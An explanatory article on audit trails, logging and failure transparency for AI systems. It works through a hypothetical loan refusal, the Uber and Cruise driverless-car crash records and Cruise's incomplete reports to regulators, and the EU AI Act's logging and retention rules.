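# Audit trails and failure transparency for AI systems

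## What an audit trail is, and why a log is not an explanation

An audit trail is a lasting record that lets other people reconstruct what a computer system did, which version did it and who authorised it. Security staff have long used such records to trace break-ins and crashes. Audit trails matter for AI because it now plays a part in decisions about credit, medical care and jobs. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that, after an error, organisations often cannot work out which version of a system was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release.

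The term "failure transparency" comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that grew out of a conference on beneficial AI. The seventh reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." It does not specify who should be able to find the cause, which records the operator has to keep, or whether the operator must tell the person harmed. It also does not cover near misses, meaning failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. The eighth principle, on courts, is stricter. When an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, it calls for a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit.

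Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called both principles much too narrow and declined to sign. Hibbard argued that many actions of advanced AI will be too subtle for people to perceive, so the public needs to know the purpose and means of every such system, whether or not anyone has reported harm. Harm from quite simple systems can go unnoticed too. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank may assume the refusal was sound and never ask about it.

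### Logs, audit trails and transcripts

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a log as a set of entries, each with information about one observable occurrence. According to *Audit Trails*, a chapter of NIST's computer security handbook, an entry should generally give the time of the event, the user, the program or command that started it, and the result. One sample in the chapter, from a mail server, gives a sender, a message size, a recipient, a delay of two seconds and the status "Sent". An administrator can tell from this that the message was sent, but not what it contained or why anyone wrote it.

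An audit trail consists of logs and records of human decisions that an organisation has kept, linked and protected so that someone else can use them later. One definition in NIST's *audit trail* glossary entry requires the record to be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events from inception to result. For language models, Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers kept in the same record as versions and test results, and they want that record to be tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect a later change even if nothing prevented it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, which describe how it actually ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments and staff training manuals. An audit trail needs both kinds, while a log holds only records from the system.

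A transcript is the full record of one run of an AI model or agent (a model that can act through software tools). It holds the inputs, the outputs, the tool calls and, if the operator keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of one such agent, argues that tracing an agent takes more than ordinary logging. If the agent modifies the wrong file, an investigator has to find out what context it used and which step introduced the error.

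Replay means rerunning the same version of a system on recorded inputs, either to reproduce an output or to test what caused it by changing one input. It requires a snapshot, which is a named version that does not change. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that relies on randomness, and that failing to do so where it is needed is malpractice. That is a fair standard for whoever controls the system, but a bank that rents a model from an outside company depends on that company to keep the old version available.

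### A refused loan application

Suppose that a bank scores loan applications with a learned model, a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from fitting it to past cases. Here the past cases are earlier loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 600. One applicant earns 32,000 a year, owes 40,000 and scores 588, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. Leaving aside what the EU AI Act and other laws require, a minimal record of the decision would look like this:

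| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Input | Application form: income 32,000, home address, sum requested |
| Model version | Credit model 4.2 |
| Retrieved data | Copy of the credit bureau's file, showing debts of 40,000 |
| Output | Score 588, refuse |
| Human reviewer | Loan officer 17, confirmed at 10:42:11 |

People who look into the refusal may want to know what happened, which version of which system did it, why, and whom the bank has told.

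The six entries establish much of what happened. The copy of the bureau's file matters because the bureau may correct the file next week, and a new search would then return different data. If the debts belong to a stranger with the same name, the copy lets an investigator find the mistake. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, insist on recording what actually occurs, since practice tends to drift from written procedure. The bank's manual may require an officer to consider each refusal, but the last entry shows that this officer confirmed the refusal four seconds after the score appeared.

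The same entry also shows that recording who made a decision doesn't establish who can explain or justify it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* treats these as separate questions. Officer 17 formally made this decision but may have no idea how the model arrived at 588.

The version entry is easy to get wrong. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) distinguishes a label, which people maintain by convention, from a digest, a short code that a computer calculates from the thing itself and that changes whenever the thing does. In one organisation's records, the release label was wrong for twelve releases in a row, while every digest was correct. A digest of the model alone may not be enough, because an AI system's behaviour can also depend on its instructions, tools and settings for retrieving data. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering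 software and running models, and found none that records a digest of that whole combination by default. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models and running agents give the combination a version number, but they place it behind a pointer that someone can redirect. These findings describe documented defaults, so a careful bank could record more. SE-ML's *Provide Audit Trails*, a practice guide for machine learning, advises keeping production logs that link each decision to the model and its training data.

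The six entries don't show whom the bank has told. Cobbe and colleagues treat disclosure as a step that needs its own records of what the organisation released, to whom, when, in what format and on what legal basis. American credit law provides for "adverse action" notices, which Kroll lists among the rights that allow people to have individual decisions reviewed. The bank would therefore also record the date and text of its letter to the applicant. If the fault lay in version 4.2 itself, that letter would not have reached the regulator or the other applicants whom that version had scored.

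### Why the reason for the refusal is missing

With older software, the log might have been enough to explain a decision. If a programmer had written the rule "refuse if debts exceed income", an entry showing that this rule had fired would also have given the reason. NIST's handbook chapter could therefore reasonably state that reviewers of an audit trail can pinpoint "how, when, and why normal operations ceased". A learned model has no such line of code to log. An ordinary log of its work shows an investigator what happened and, with good version records, which system did it, but not why.

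A little arithmetic shows what is lost. Let *I* be the applicant's income and *D* the applicant's debts, both in thousands, and consider three models that the bank might have been running:

- Model A: score = 500 + 4*I* − *D*
- Model B: score = 668 − 2*D*
- Model C: score = 600, minus 12 for anyone living in one particular postal district

With *I* = 32, *D* = 40 and an address in that district, each model gives 588. Under model A, the applicant would have been approved with 3,000 more income. Under model B, no amount of extra income would have helped, but 6,000 less debt would have. Under model C, the applicant needed a different address. The record would be the same in all three cases except for the version entry, and nobody can work out the formula from the label "4.2" or from a digest.

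The bank can find out more if it has kept a snapshot. It can replay the application with an income of 35,000 and see whether the refusal turns into an approval, then restore the income and change the address. Someone has to run this experiment, but the record makes it possible because it preserves the inputs and identifies the version.

Even a successful experiment may not give a single reason. If the bank was using model A, 3,000 more income would have changed the result. So would 12,000 less debt, or 1,500 more income together with 6,000 less debt. Which of these to call *the* reason depends on what would be useful to the person asking. Real models can have far more inputs, and the effect of one input can depend on the values of others.

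An investigator may also need to know why a model uses the formula it does. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to rely on the quality of a borrower's clothing because good clothes go with higher income. Replay could show that the clothes tipped the decision, but not how the model came to depend on them or whether anyone at the bank had considered if it should. For that, an investigator needs the training data and the records of how the bank designed and tested the model.

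A chain of thought does not necessarily supply the missing reason, because it is one more output of the system. Suppose the bank used a language model that wrote "the applicant's debts are too high" before refusing. The transcript would include that sentence, but the model could have produced the same words even if its result depended on the postal district. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what produced its output, and researchers have to test for it by experiment. Kroll warned in 2018 that computer systems can attach plausible explanations to wrong answers as well as right ones, and that people tend to trust an answer more when it comes from a machine.

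### Traceability and explanation

Traceability, in the narrow sense, is the ability to follow the steps from input to result, while the explanation that matters to the applicant is knowing what would have changed the result. *Audit-as-code* (2026), a proposal for checking AI systems continuously, measures the two separately. It defines traceability as how far someone can reconstruct and verify an output from the input, data, code, configuration and model version. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, instead combines traceability with comprehensibility, because both depend on an organisation knowing what its system does. Combining them may be sensible for grading an organisation, but a single refusal can be traceable without being explained, since the bank could trace every step and still not know whether it was running A, B or C.

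Policy documents do not always distinguish logs from explanations. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* asks, where feasible and useful, for information on the "factors, processes and/or logic" behind a decision, so that those affected can understand the output. A bank could respond by describing its process when the applicant wanted to know the factors.

Kroll uses "traceability" in a wider sense. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), it requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. This view builds on the 2018 paper, which calls it a category error to describe a computer system as inscrutable. Somebody decided that the model was fit for lending, had grounds for thinking so, and can be required to produce them. Kroll therefore emphasizes testing the system before and during use more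 than explaining each output. The clothing model should have failed such testing before it scored any applicants.

Cobbe and colleagues reach a similar position from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts generally ask whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right, and the law imposes no general duty to give reasons. A decision-maker must, however, consider all relevant information and no irrelevant information. A reviewer could examine the loan decision in the same way without understanding how the model works, by checking which factors the designers selected, what data they trained it on, what the bank entered for this applicant and what the officer relied on. If the postal district is among the inputs and has no proper bearing on credit, the reviewer has found a fault, whatever weight the model gave it. Cobbe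 and colleagues call a process that allows this "reviewable", and want records from every stage: commissioning, model building, decision-making and later investigation.

This answer serves a regulator or a court well, but it is less useful to the applicant, who learns that the process was improper but not whether a smaller debt would have secured the loan. As Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge, it can also miss the use of a forbidden factor. A learned model can pick up the factor through a proxy, a seemingly harmless input that varies with it, and the list of inputs would then show nothing wrong.

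Ten thousand entries like the one above would show whether applicants from one district fared worse than others with the same income and debts, which would help distinguish model C from model A. Kroll cites a similar investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, a tool that informs American bail decisions, wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Such a comparison can expose a pattern of harm without establishing what decided any one person's case.

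Recording everything also causes problems. Cobbe and colleagues point out that too many records can make the useful ones hard to find, and that detailed files on people's lives are themselves a privacy risk. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting the record-keeping that accountability rules had introduced.

The applicant cannot run the replay. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*, on government use of algorithms, argues that counterfactual explanations ("with 3,000 more income you would have got the loan") and transparency about the system both promise to empower individuals but leave them dependent on others. The refused borrower is in much the same position, because the bank holds the snapshot, chooses which inputs to vary and decides which of the true answers to put in the letter.

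## Crash records of driverless cars: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and autonomous systems, which would continuously record what a machine senses and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why it had caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that all driverless cars should have to carry one standard version. Two later crashes are good tests of the idea because both cars kept detailed records of their own operation. Investigators could nearly explain a death in Arizona in 2018 from Uber's records. Cruise's records of a collision in San Francisco in 2023 were also revealing, but the company left the worst part of the collision out of its reports.

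### What the black box would hold

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a data recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder holds one record identifying the robot, its maker and a responsible person, and another summarising what is in storage. The rest are time-stamped records of the robot's operation, with fields for the commands sent to each motor, the position it actually reached, sensor readings, sound clips, camera stills, people's commands and the robot's replies. Another field holds a code for the robot's decision, with room for a reason.

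In the draft's worked example, most of a small wheeled robot's infrared sensors read 0.05, while two on one side read 0.23 and 0.15. The record also has the positions of both wheels and the decision code 0020, with the words "obstacle detected". An investigator could trace the robot's behavior from sensor reading to decision to movement, which nobody could do with the bank's score of 588.

The draft requires less than the example suggests. The decision field, all the sensor fields and even the robot's version number are optional, and a maker that fills in the decision may leave the reason blank. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, which would catch accidental corruption. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which someone who edited a record could recalculate, so the box is not tamper-evident.

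Data flows only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the box is full, it overwrites its oldest records. Existing recorders do the same, and *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives their typical capacity as 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft and as little as 30 seconds for a car. The draft's suggested interval of two seconds between readings for motors and short-range sensors may suit a slow indoor robot, but a car at 45 mph covers about 130 feet in that time.

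### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained Uber's data for the whole 39-minute trip and had the company play back the sensor readings. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

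To read the Uber crash record, one needs to know how the car's system predicted movement. The system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on the label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It then predicted a path from the goal and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, it stopped using positions from before the change. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary.

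| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
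| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the system changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, which could have shown that she was crossing the road. Any label that lasted for a moment was wrong, and the system predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

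At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second then, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within the limits Uber had set on its braking. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

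Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44.8 mph needs about 140 feet to stop under both limits. The car had enough room 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet away, but the system wrongly predicted that the pedestrian's path would be in the next lane, clear of the car. At 1.2 seconds, little more than 70 feet remained, too little to stop in.

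### Why Uber's log came close to an explanation

The log recorded the system's intermediate states as well as its final action. It had separate entries for the label, predicted path and planned manoeuvre, and Uber's engineers could explain the rule that led from one to the next. In the loan example, three different formulas fitted the same record, but here an investigator could identify the rule that discarded earlier positions and see it take effect each time the label changed.

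The car began to slow about 1.5 seconds before impact for a right turn on its route, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Without those states, the speed readings would have wrongly suggested that it was reacting to Herzberg.

Uber also used the explanation to decide what to change. After the crash, it altered the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate, and because Uber had changed many things at once, it doesn't show how much any one change contributed.

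The timeline lists every label but does not show what in the lidar data made a woman with a bicycle look like a vehicle. A slight communication delay also makes it unclear whether the final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

The driving log alone could not establish the cause of the 2018 Uber crash. A camera facing the operator showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds, towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators were among the contributing factors. To reach those conclusions, it drew on video, company procedures and interviews about how Uber ran its tests, none of which a black box would contain.

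The investigators could check Uber's data against one other source, Volvo's factory-fitted control modules, which had separately recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. Where the two sets of data overlapped, the figures for the car's movement agreed.

### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

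Cruise had the engineering consultancy Exponent study the car's behaviour and the law firm Quinn Emanuel study what the company told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with California's utilities commission.

Exponent could explain why the car dragged the woman. Just before the impact, the car's lidar detected only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. It therefore treated the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this. It stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Like Uber's car, it had lost track of whether the object was a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference to what it did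 after the collision, because the software responded in the same way to anything that was not a vehicle. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied and could not guarantee that the data was complete.

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second clip that ended before the car dragged the woman. A 45-second video that included the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify staff until 6:28, once all the car's other data had uploaded. An engineering manager had already worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and posted this at 3:45 in a chat channel with 77 employees. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had been told before the first meeting with officials that morning.

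| Date and time | Recipient | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 9:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | Played the full video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging |
| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Tried to play the full video, which failed before the dragging, and did not mention it |
| 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Played a video, but the two sides dispute which one; did not mention the dragging |
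| 3 October, into the afternoon | Reporters | Showed a clip ending at the impact and told them that the car had then come to a complete stop |
| 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Sent the full video |
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Filed a one-day report that omitted the dragging |
| 10 or 11 October | NHTSA | Filed a ten-day report with no updates |
| 13 October | DMV | Uploaded the full video |
| 3 November | NHTSA | Filed a report that described the dragging |

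Cruise employees said they had also shown the full video to the city's police, fire and transport agencies on 3 October and discussed the dragging with them. With other officials, Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Notes from a preparatory meeting that morning show that one of the company's lawyers considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue", but nobody raised it with NHTSA. The public first learned of the dragging on 6 October from *Forbes*, which had heard of it from a local politician.

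Cruise assigned the one-day report to a paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging. The lawyers who reviewed his draft changed some of its wording but did not add the dragging. Before the ten-day report, he asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident and on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition, and the paralegal filed the same account again.

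Cruise's records of its own conduct were much poorer than the car's records of the crash. DMV officials insisted they had never seen the dragging, while most of the Cruise staff at the meeting believed they had played the full video. A forensic search of the presenter's computer couldn't establish which account was right. The disclosure records that Cobbe and colleagues recommend would have been useful here. Cruise's incident database also logged which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs from the scene.

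### Findings and penalties

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that executives had been fixated on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. Colleagues recalled one participant in the DMV meeting saying afterwards that "we dodged a bullet", but the firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators.

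That finding warrants caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Federal prosecutors later charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for the charge in November 2024. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that it cooperate and run a safety compliance programme.

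On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Newsday reported. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

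NHTSA penalised Cruise even though the agency had received the full video about an hour before the one-day report. The report form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and the video did not meet that requirement. I think this fits the rule's purpose, because a regulator with many crashes to review needs to know which part of a recording to watch.

### The Standing General Order

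Cruise broke NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from June 2021. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names and serves with it, which make vehicles or equipment with automated driving or "Level 2" driver assistance, or operate automated vehicles. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. The order covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

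When Cruise filed its reports, a company had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) now allows five calendar days. That deadline applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or if an air bag deploys. For automated vehicles, but not Level 2 systems, it also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles, generally those they expect to cause more than $1,000 in damage, by the fifteenth of the following month. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that the amendment kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some reporting requirements.

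The time allowed for reporting a crash starts when the company has notice of it, and a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order leaves some gaps. It counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact, so companies don't have to report a car that narrowly misses a pedestrian. They may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential, including the version of the driving system and the written narrative, where Cruise made its omission. Reports can also contain basic errors. NHTSA has acknowledged that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

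Mondaq reported that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule and that the order would expire in April 2026. The third amendment, which the Department of Transportation says was issued on 24 April 2025, replaced that expiry date. It runs for three years from its issue, so the duty to report lasts until April 2028 unless NHTSA changes it. In its 2026 filing on the paperwork involved, the department still treats the order as binding.

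### When the maker holds the data

A report under the order alerts NHTSA to a crash that deserves attention, but it does not give the people hurt in the crash the car's data. They may have to sue for it, and *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how difficult that can be. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

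Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers. During the lawsuit, Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs then hired a specialist, who recovered a copy from the car's Autopilot computer, along with evidence that the upload had reached Tesla. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

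In Tempe, the NTSB could compare Uber's data with Volvo's, and Uber cooperated. The Benavides plaintiffs had to find their own copy of the data, which they could do only because the car's computer had survived and the deleted file was still recoverable.

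## The EU AI Act: what high-risk systems must log

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require companies to build automatic logging into AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment and identifying people from a distance by their faces. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that need outside approval under EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The logging duties fall on both the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A bank that uses a credit model is a deployer, and is also the provider if it built the model itself.

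Uber's and Cruise's cars would fall outside these rules even if they drove in Europe. The Act lists motor vehicles in Section B of Annex I and leaves such requirements for them to vehicle law.

### Article 12, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 12* begins with a design requirement that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. A register that staff fill in by hand would not meet this requirement. "Lifetime" refers to how long the system must be able to record events, not how long anyone must keep the logs.

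The second paragraph asks for a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The log must record events relevant to three tasks:

- **Spotting risks and major changes.** The risks are those to health, safety or fundamental rights. The major change is a "substantial modification", which Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* defines as one that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A bank that began using its credit model to screen tenants would be altering its purpose.
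- **Post-market monitoring.** The provider must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs once customers are using it.
- **Monitoring by the deployer.** The bank must watch the system in use so that it can warn the provider and stop using it if something goes wrong. Separate articles deal with reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

For most high-risk systems, the article specifies nothing more. It does not mention inputs, outputs or the model version, and leaves the provider to work out which events are relevant. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for finding gaps in a company's compliance, treats a system ID, an operator ID and several other fields as mandatory, but for a credit model that is an interpretation of the law. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests a fuller list in a non-binding guide, including the model's version and settings,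 the input data and their source, and the outputs. These would cover most of the bank's record of the refused loan.

Article 12 also does not require a tamper-evident log. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a Commission discussion site, objects that the log is the operator's account of its own behaviour, and that someone who distrusts the operator cannot check it, however detailed it is. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several AI agents share a decision, no single log captures all of it.

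### A sample entry for face recognition

The third paragraph is more specific, but it applies only to remote biometric identification systems. These identify people, generally at a distance and without their active participation, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a reference database. In the example below, police lawfully search recorded footage from a railway station for a robbery suspect in January 2028. The first four lines are the legal minimum, and an investigator would also want the others.

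| Entry | Content | In the Article 12(3) minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Period of use | 14 January 2028, 09:12:30 to 09:31:05 | Yes |
| Reference database | Wanted persons, copy of 13 January | Yes |
| Input that led to a match | Face from camera 6, filmed 12 January, 18:04:11 | Yes |
| People who verified the result | Officers 31 and 58 | Yes |
| Person identified | Database entry 20417 | No |
| Similarity score | 0.83, with a threshold of 0.80 | No |
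| Model version | Face matcher 2.6 | No |
| What each officer concluded, and when | Both confirmed, 09:33 and 09:34 | No |

The example log names two officers because Article 14(5) forbids a deployer to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, so a real police log might name only one officer.

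If the police arrested the wrong person, the minimum entry would give an investigator the image, the database and the names of two people to question. It would not show how close the match was or which version of the software made it. Replaying the search would require that version and the dated copy of the database. The general duty in the second paragraph may well require some of the missing details, but a provider has to infer that. AESIA's sample adds the person identified, the confidence level, the camera and any software updates. The sample is for a system that records staff attendance, which may not count as "remote" if employees present themselves to the camera.

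The minimum also covers only inputs that led to a match. If the robber walked past camera 6 and the system failed to recognise him, the police need not have any record of it. There is a good reason for this limit, since logging every input would mean storing the faces of thousands of passers-by, but nobody could use the required log to find out how often the system misses people.

Recording who checked a system's output can be difficult. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging partly to meet Article 12. Its developers could then trace errors, but the log recorded only the customer organisation, not the individual who had checked a result. To record the individual, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, and it might have faced privacy objections.

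### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Each must keep only the logs under its control, so a deployer may hold very few if the model runs on the provider's servers. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so they may keep the logs of a loan decision for longer than six months.

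Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. According to Recital 71, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), this documentation should cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and how the provider trained and tested it. In Chappidi and colleagues' terms, these are records *about* the system, as distinct from records *from* it, which the Act requires to be kept for at least six months.

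Suppose an employer uses AI to rank staff for promotion every January. One employee is passed over in 2028 and again in 2029, and she begins to suspect that the system is biased against women. If the employer kept its logs for only six months, the 2028 entries were deleted that July. The documentation would still show what data the provider trained the model on and whether it had tested for bias, but not what information the system received about her, how it scored her against her colleagues or who approved the ranking. She might still find a design flaw, but she would not find out if someone had attached another employee's appraisal to her file. Rerunning the 2028 ranking might also be impossible, because Article 18 covers documents, not a working copy of the model.

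An employer that runs a system once a year and keeps its logs for only six months would arguably be breaking the law, since six months is hardly "appropriate" for that system. But the six-month minimum is much easier to check than whether a retention period is appropriate. *ComplianceAtlas* checks a company's stated retention period only against the six-month minimum, so this employer would pass.

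By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can demand erasure in some circumstances. The AI Act leaves those rules intact, and both retention clauses apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. AESIA therefore advises secure deletion after an appropriate period. The employer's log would contain scores and assessors' comments about every candidate, most of whom will never bring a complaint.

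The GDPR makes exceptions to its deletion requirements for legal obligations and legal claims. An employer that can explain why it needs two years of promotion records has a reasonable case for keeping them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limiting access by role and building a way to extract only the evidence needed for a dispute. The employer could, for instance, keep scores and model versions for longer than free-text comments, but deleting the comments earlier might remove the evidence of bias.

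Under powers that the EU added in 2026, the Commission's AI Office may order a company to retain data. This applies only to systems that the office supervises, chiefly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. An order cannot restore entries that the company has already deleted. The Commission-site post describes a hypothetical dispute in which someone requests a log eighteen months after the event, a year after the six-month minimum would have expired.

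### The two draft standards

The EU expects technical standards to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The two drafts on logging are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, and prEN 18229-1, a European one that also covers transparency and human oversight. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical foundation, while the European standards refer to it and map its content onto the Act.

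The draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that should trigger an entry by where they come from:

| Source | Triggers in the draft | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes | The model refuses an application |
| Automated monitoring | Attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, drift in the model | Refusals in one postal district rise sharply |
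| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | A loan officer overrules a refusal |

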